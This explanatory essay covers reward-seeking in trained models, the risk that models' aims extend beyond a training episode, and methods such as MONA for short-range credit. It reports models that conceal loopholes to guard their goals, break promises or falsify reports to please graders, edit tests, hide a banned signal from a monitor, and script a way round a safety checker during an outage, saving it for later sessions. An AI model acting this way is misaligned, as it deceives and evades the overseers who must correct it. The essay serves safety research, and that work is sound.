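In a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, Anders distinguishes two kinds of model that want reward for its own sake. On-episode reward seekers want reward only on their current training episode, while beyond-episode reward seekers also want it for a larger "self", such as every copy with the same weights. Anders considers the second kind much more dangerous, because its copies have a reason to cooperate and to hide misbehaviour that would get the model withdrawn.

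The wider aim might even develop first. Developers refer to a model by a single name and train all its copies to share one character, so a model that starts to pursue reward may do so on behalf of all of them. Anders cites one piece of weak evidence, from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. When they asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that detects cheating, it reasoned about how to weaken the prompt, although nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode.

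How training affects this wider aim depends on whether episodes affect one another. Suppose the coding assistant cheats on a task, and a separate episode then rewards it for an honest account of what it did. An on-episode reward seeker confesses and gets the reward. A beyond-episode reward seeker may conceal the trick to keep it usable in future episodes, and so score lower. Similarly, if several copies work on one codebase and each is scored on its own part, a copy that stops to help the others loses reward. Leaving clues for future episodes also takes effort, and a monitor might penalise it.

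Resets that perfectly isolate episodes keep training from penalising wider aims as well as from rewarding them. If nothing an agent does can affect another episode, a beyond-episode reward seeker behaves just like an on-episode one and earns the same reward, so training creates no pressure to change it. Anders thinks that current training mostly lacks interactions between episodes and that they will become more common.

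When interactions penalise a wider aim, training can narrow the aim or teach the model to hide it. Anders calls the second outcome goal-guarding. The model gives up beyond-episode reward for now and behaves in the way training rewards, which avoids updates that would change what it cares about. This requires the model to understand the training process and plan around it. Carlsmith's remedy for beyond-episode goals depends on the model lacking that understanding. Developers could offer a coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and penalise it for accepting. A model that knows it is in training might refuse the trade just to protect its goal.

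Anders gives several reasons to expect narrowing more often than hiding. Reasoning about other episodes takes time that brings no reward. The two aims are also so similar that a small change to the weights could turn the wider one into the narrower one. And beyond-episode reward seekers get chances to act on their aim during training. A model that aimed to fill the universe with paperclips couldn't start yet, but one that aims for reward for its copies can help a copy today, and training can weaken the aim each time it does.

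Other considerations point the opposite way. A model that pursues reward has already learned a lot about how developers oversee it, which is most of what it needs to hide its aims. A wider aim might also spread after training, through notes kept in persistent memory stores. If a model that seeks reward only on the current episode reads notes from earlier sessions that treat all copies as one team, its aims could drift without any change to its weights. It would have little reason to resist, because a slight drift hardly changes what it does on the current episode. Most safety evaluations would be over by then. Anders offers this drift as a possibility that needs investigation.

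For near-future deployments, Anders tentatively assigns 55 per cent to on-episode reward seekers, 25 per cent to beyond-episode reward seekers that guard their goals and 20 per cent to those that don't. These probabilities are conditional on a model being one of the three types, so they don't imply that any particular model has a 45 per cent chance of wanting reward beyond its episode.

### When training rewards helping later tasks

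Anders expects developers to reward each part of a shared project separately, because the feedback is less noisy. For sequences of tasks, however, several published methods credit an action for what happens on later tasks. This weakens the penalty on aims that extend beyond the current task, and can turn it into a reward.

In the confession example, suppose that the assistant has three more tasks after its report. An honest report scores 1 and a dishonest one scores 0, but honesty leads the developers to close the loophole, and the assistant then fails the remaining tasks. If it hides the loophole, it passes all three. The return for the report depends on which formula the developers use:

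| Credit for the report | Return for honesty | Return for concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Seq-RL's split of 85 and 15 per cent | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| LaMer's discount of 0.6 per later attempt | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Equal average, as in *Connect the Dots* | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Seq-RL's formula would still teach honesty, though less strongly, while the last two would teach concealment. None of these methods trains on confessions, and developers could avoid the problem by crediting each report only for its own honesty. But the example shows that a model can learn to protect a trick for later tasks without aims beyond its episode, because tasks that share credit with the report are part of the episode.

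The penalty doesn't disappear altogether. It moves to the end of the longer span, where there are fewer chances to apply it. In the daily example, the best policy for an episode of several days is to give 10 points on every day but the last and then take 1. An agent with unlimited aims would give on the last day too. Leaving out any gift inherited at the start, the totals are:

| Length of episode | Best policy | Giving every day | Share of reward lost |
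|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 7 days | 61 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 70 days | 691 | 690 | 0.1% |

Longer episodes therefore weaken the training pressure that favours agents whose aims stop at the episode boundary over agents whose aims don't. An agent that can't tell which day is the last would learn to give every day, since giving is rewarded six times out of seven in a seven-day episode. Its behaviour would then have effects beyond the episode, even if it hid nothing and had no particular theory of its own identity. Real agents may often be unable to tell which task is the last, because a task near the end of a training sequence doesn't have to look different from the others.

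Turner's point still applies to this argument about incentives. Training that favours giving every day might produce an agent that wants later agents to do well, or one that just has a habit of giving.

### Measuring whether models try to please the grader

The most direct evidence on whether training produces a desire for reward comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a capabilities-only reinforcement-learning run with no safety training.

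Some of these checkpoints wrote openly about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But such examples are a poor basis for measurement, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, or recognise that the prompt is a test.

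The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader rewards and what another authority prefers. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader rewards compact list-building code and users prefer explicit loops. A second copy trained on the reverse. If R is how often a copy writes the compact form, the measure is

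R(grader wants compact, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want compact)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader more than the users. The test sets the two against each other because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and follow it for the users' sake.

Højmark and colleagues did this for three features of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader during training. Their preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so the trend wasn't a general change in how the models responded to the documents. The trend toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and mixed on some others.

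They then made the conflict more serious. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
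| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two open models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. For the compact-code feature, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more deeply.

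This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks will be rewarded, which counts against the strongest reading of Turner's view. But it doesn't show that the models are reward optimizers by his definition, because they never had to choose between finishing the task and getting the reward. The trend also comes from a single run of one model family, and the tasks were mostly short.

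The method can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later (instrumental reward-seeking). Both would write compact code if they believed the grader rewarded it, and both would break the promise. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what a model believes a high score leads to. If a model stopped trying to please the grader once it believed scores could no longer affect its future, that would be evidence of an instrumental motive.

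The results also do not distinguish on-episode from beyond-episode reward seekers, because each test involved a conflict within one task. They do not measure how willing a model would be to give up reward now for reward on a later task.

### Monitoring for long-range deception

Anthropic used automated tools to scan internal use of Fable 5.1 for behaviour that beyond-episode aims would be expected to cause. It reports finding no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight, no deliberate underperformance on evaluations and no overtly malicious actions. The model did get round a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions. Anthropic judged that in these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.

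In one case, a near-final version of the model did act beyond its current task. During an outage of the software that checks commands for safety, it wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file. It then saved the method as a reusable skill so that it could work around future outages. An agent that routinely saves useful tools could do this without a long-run aim, and Anthropic doesn't report that training had credited the model for success in later sessions. Still, the model stored a way around oversight where later sessions could find it, and drift through notes, as Anders describes it, would require a route of this kind.

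The monitors found no long-range deception, which is reassuring about common, careless forms of it. This is weaker evidence about a model trying to protect its goals, since such a model would avoid doing anything the monitors could recognise. Anthropic's separate automated audit covered very long tasks and work involving several agents relatively thinly, and these are the settings where wider credit would matter most. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models the company had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

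The system card's figures on grader awareness are in tension with the o3 results but don't contradict them. From the start of reinforcement learning, the model mentioned a grader in most of its longer agentic coding episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention one, and the rate stayed roughly constant as training continued. In alignment-related environments, the rate was around 5 per cent at the end of training. The o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to the grader over time, but a model can mention a grader without changing its behaviour in response. The high rate in long episodes is also hard to interpret, because a longer transcript gives the model more chances to mention a grader at least once.

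Neither Anthropic nor Højmark and colleagues varied how far credit reached. Froger and colleagues did, but they didn't measure aims. Researchers could test the link between credit and aims directly by training copies of one model on the same forty-task sessions, with credit stopping after one task, six tasks or all forty, and then offering each copy chances to give up reward for the benefit of tasks at different distances. If a copy's sacrifices stopped where its credit had stopped, that would fit an on-episode reward seeker. Sacrifices that continued past that point could come from a habit or from a wider aim. To tell which, the researchers could change what the copy believed about later rewards and see whether its sacrifices changed.

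## Training for long tasks with short-range credit

Developers who worry that long-range credit will broaden a model's aims could keep credit short-range. Some evidence suggests that agents could still handle long tasks. The SUPO search agents handled many more summaries than they had in training, and practice with long histories gave Muse Glimmer-30B nearly all the accuracy of Seq-RL without any credit for later tasks. In both cases, though, the agents mostly had to keep using a skill for longer. Other long tasks depend on an early step that earns no reward until much later, so short-range credit needs a substitute for that reward.

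### Mistakes that the next turn can repair

*COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code over several turns, describes a kind of task in which short-range credit loses little. Suppose the coding assistant has several turns to write a function. On each turn it writes a complete program and then sees the results of some public tests. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) uses this set-up and gives 1 point for a program that also passes private tests. A poor second program does little harm to the third, because the assistant can write the third from scratch.

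*COBALT* calls such a task one-step recoverable. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let V\*(s) be the return from acting as well as possible throughout. The condition is

−1 ≤ Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) ≤ 0

This condition is easy to meet when the whole task gives at most 1 point, since no mistake can lose more than that. The argument for short credit depends on a stronger claim, which *COBALT* adopts from earlier work, that for code the difference equals R(s, a) − max R(s, a′). A poor program therefore loses only the reward it missed on its own turn, and training can treat each turn as a separate bandit problem, as early chatbot training did with each reply. For multi-turn coding, *MURPHY* (2025) instead passes a discounted share of later turns' rewards back to unsuccessful earlier turns.

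A memory store works differently. If the assistant never records that the production server runs Python 3.9, it can't recover that fact in session 3, however skilled it is. Training with short-range credit can teach the assistant to record the fact only if someone judges the note when the assistant writes it.

### Approval in place of later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a training method built around such judgements. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired plan whose steps produce that return only in combination. For example, an assistant might write weak tests and then write code that passes them.

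Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

whereas MONA looks for the action that maximises

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model.

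In training, the agent works through the task as usual, and the overseer rates each step without using its actual results. The trainer then splits the record into one-step episodes and updates the agent on each step using only that step's reward and rating, so later rewards don't affect the updates for earlier steps.

In the daily example, taking earns 1 point now, while giving earns only what the overseer thinks the gift is worth. If the overseer expects the gift to bring 10 points tomorrow and scores it accordingly, the agent will learn to give. If the overseer overlooks the gift, the agent will learn to take. The update uses the overseer's forecast rather than the next day's result, so an agent whose overseer expects 10 points would learn to give even if every gift got lost overnight.

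Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent has no incentive to control any state or reward beyond the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad step look promising.

### Three test environments

In the first test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the agent to submit the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent had the same rewards, except that the code's score did not count towards the test-writing step. It earned less reward in training but did better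 on hidden tests.

In episode 43 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) suggested to David Lindner, one of the method's inventors, that rewarding correctness gives the agent no reason to prefer demanding tests, since a trivial test can be just as correct. Lindner replied that the rating model probably favoured thorough tests a little anyway, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He thought this preference was realistic, because a human rater would also find ten identical tests odd.

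The result therefore depends on an overseer who at least slightly prefers the better step. Ordinary training also included this preference, but the rating of the tests had only a tenth of the weight of the code's score, so writing easy tests increased the total reward.

In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

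The agent with ordinary training beat that score and almost never triggered a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. The agent had learned to describe a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical finances, and to base its decision on the tone. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the agent with ordinary training still hid it. The model was probably reluctant to mention nationality from the start, so pressure from the monitor doesn't explain the hiding.

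Both of these tasks have only two steps. The third, Camera Dropbox, allows up to 50 moves on a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. Agents with a one-step horizon and accurate approval did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. MONA also removed the cheating from an agent that began training with a policy of always cheating, so it does more than steer exploration away from the cheat.

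The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task properly, so the overseer was close to ideal. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, although some horizons still gave good performance without cheating. A fourth test, in which two agents could have colluded in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because the agents with ordinary training did not settle into collusion either.

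### Approval that depends on outcomes

Computing approval from results can bring the cheating back. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and based approval on whether that copy decided correctly. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy used nationality too. The researchers point out that a prediction market could cause the same problem. If traders noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the slanted summary without knowing why it worked.

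In practice, overseers will often be learned models. Heath (2026) tried one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. This overseer used two classifiers, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and gave approval based on the difference between their predictions.

| Training | Cheated (%) | Did the task as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
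| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The first two rows use data that the original team released, so they check its published result rather than replicate it with new data. The third comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the run doesn't show whether a learned overseer would stay safe once the agent had trained long enough to become competent.

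### What an overseer cannot foresee

An agent trained with MONA can become better than its overseer, but it learns only from steps whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals an expert's own estimate of future success, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards.

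Their example of what this excludes is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an expert overseer would probably have given it a low rating. Similarly, a coding assistant that reorganised a module for reasons its reviewer couldn't follow would get no credit for making the next six tasks easier.

The published tests don't measure this loss. In the programming task, MONA produced better code than ordinary training, and in the loan task it lost only the reward that depended on nationality. In each environment, ordinary training earned its extra reward through behaviour that the researchers had defined as cheating. A fair estimate of the loss would require tasks in which some surprising strategies are good and a language model must take many more than two steps.

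Developers can soften the restriction by counting the real rewards from the next few steps and using approval for everything after that, or by rating larger chunks of work. Both options give the agent more room to cheat before approval applies. Agents can cheat even within a single step. In the programming task, they sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers penalized long programs to discourage this. The researchers advise against using MONA on today's systems because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking in them.

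Overseers can also be wrong about the future. Filan cites an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about an AI writing a book. A reader may approve the first paragraph expecting a bestseller, without realising that the book will turn into propaganda for AI. The reward given after that paragraph reinforces the start of a long plan that the reader would have rejected.

### A model that cares about one action

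In the Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers, Mallen suggests using MONA to produce return-on-the-action seekers, which care only about the reward for the current action. Training with a single final reward can't favour them over models that want reward on the whole episode, but separate approval for each step can. It would favour them over a model that gave up approval on one step to raise the reward on later steps.

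Developers would then set approval to zero for deployment and tell the model so, perhaps with a little extra training. Every action's return would again equal the final reward, so the model would work towards a distant result as effectively as an ordinary reward seeker.

Mallen thinks such a model might be safer because a takeover would require it to cooperate across several actions. It couldn't count on a reward for helping, because once one action gave it control of the reward system, it would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that had helped. At each action, it would also have an incentive to leave the risky parts to other actions. Mallen doesn't put much weight on these obstacles, because rewarding the earlier actions would require almost no sacrifice, and even slight concern for them would be enough. He also notes that MONA might produce a mix of other motives instead.

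The proposal is untested, and setting approval to zero restores some of the long-range incentive that training removed. In deployment, the model would have as much reason on Monday to act for Friday's final reward as an ordinary reward seeker would. The two would differ mainly once someone, or the model itself, could reward the model's actions separately.

### Long aims from short episodes

Carlsmith's example of a company that rewards a model now for actions likely to raise long-term profit also applies to MONA, although he wrote it before the method existed. The company can't wait a year for each reward, so it bases rewards on forecasts and hopes the model will come to value the profits themselves. If that works, the model has a goal that extends far beyond its episodes, even though no update depended on what happened a year later.

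Carlsmith points out that the evaluator's forecasts, rather than the length of the episode, then limit how far ahead the model learns to look. Forecasts are also less precise than real results. An evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. If developers waited three years to give the reward, they could distinguish a model that avoids the harm from one that disregards it. With forecasts alone, they know less about which goal they have instilled. The model might also learn something else, such as how to please the evaluator today.

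The overseer's approval in MONA is a forecast of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues' proof covers only what training rewards, and they concede that a model with a character of its own could pursue hacks that training never encouraged. They did not test whether a trained agent would give up present reward for a later outcome that its overseer had not approved.

The risk presumably depends on what the overseer judges. Rating a test for thoroughness gives a model little practice in pursuing distant outcomes, while rating a decision for its likely effect on the company in three years gives it a lot. Developers who want the model to have short-term goals, as well as short-range credit, therefore have a reason to limit the overseer's judgments to the immediate work, although approval would then lose some of the foresight it is supposed to supply.

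Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Mallen published in May 2026, suggests a way to get long-term judgement from models with short-term aims by chaining forecasts. A model could be scored this week on how well it predicted next week's forecast, and only the last forecast in the chain would be scored against the real outcome. Mallen warns that this could make it easier for outsiders to manipulate models with long-term promises, and that gaming a long-term measurement could do more damage than gaming a short-term one.

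### Simpler ways to limit the reach of credit

To limit credit to a single subtask, developers have to treat each subtask as a separate episode and avoid calculating its reward from the final result. Giving each subtask its own reward is not enough. Ordinary training in the MONA experiments also had a reward for each step, but it still reinforced cheating because the second step's reward counted towards the first.

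Coordination suffers because a sub-agent rewarded only for its own module gains nothing by making the next one easier to write. Mallen still recommends giving reward-seeking models small assignments, such as improving one part of pretraining on a small budget instead of advancing AI as a whole. He compares the lost efficiency to bureaucracy in a large organisation, but Redwood Research gives no measurement of it. *SkillRise* is somewhat reassuring because it did well without crediting task-solving for later results, though it still credited its notes with later rewards.

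Researchers have more directly measured the drawbacks of training on long histories without downstream credit. When Muse Glimmer-30B practised single tasks this way, it lost little accuracy compared with full Seq-RL but produced longer outputs. Froger and colleagues report an average of about 14,800 output tokens per software issue and 6,100 per search task. Full Seq-RL also needed 18 to 36 per cent fewer turns. The tasks were independent, so the loss in accuracy may not be as small in projects where early choices constrain later ones.

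Developers can also leave training unchanged and reset the agent between tasks in deployment. A reset doesn't change an aim the model already has, but it removes the notes and files through which one session could influence the next. Redwood Research lists persistent memory as one way an ambitious goal in one copy of a model could spread to others, and recommends limiting channels that people can't read.

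Froger and colleagues' comparison of fresh starts with long sessions shows roughly how such resets would affect ordinary tasks. Average success would stay about the same or, for DeepSeek v4 Pro, improve. Reliability would improve more widely. In eight of nine comparisons, starting fresh increased the share of tasks that a model solved on every run, by 8 to 16 points for DeepSeek. However, resets would lose the savings in effort that long sessions provide.

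Resets would rule out tasks that depend on earlier sessions, like those in *MemoryArena*. Resets also share the main drawback of context swapping, which is that the agent never gets to know one user or codebase.

One compromise would be to have memory expire after a fixed period, which would eventually remove faulty scripts, such as the one that stopped at 130 contacts, but still let the agent reuse recent work. Nobody appears to have measured how the length of that period affects success, effort or the spread of unwanted aims. A single period might also suit few users, because a note about the production server stays useful for much longer than one about a half-finished fix.
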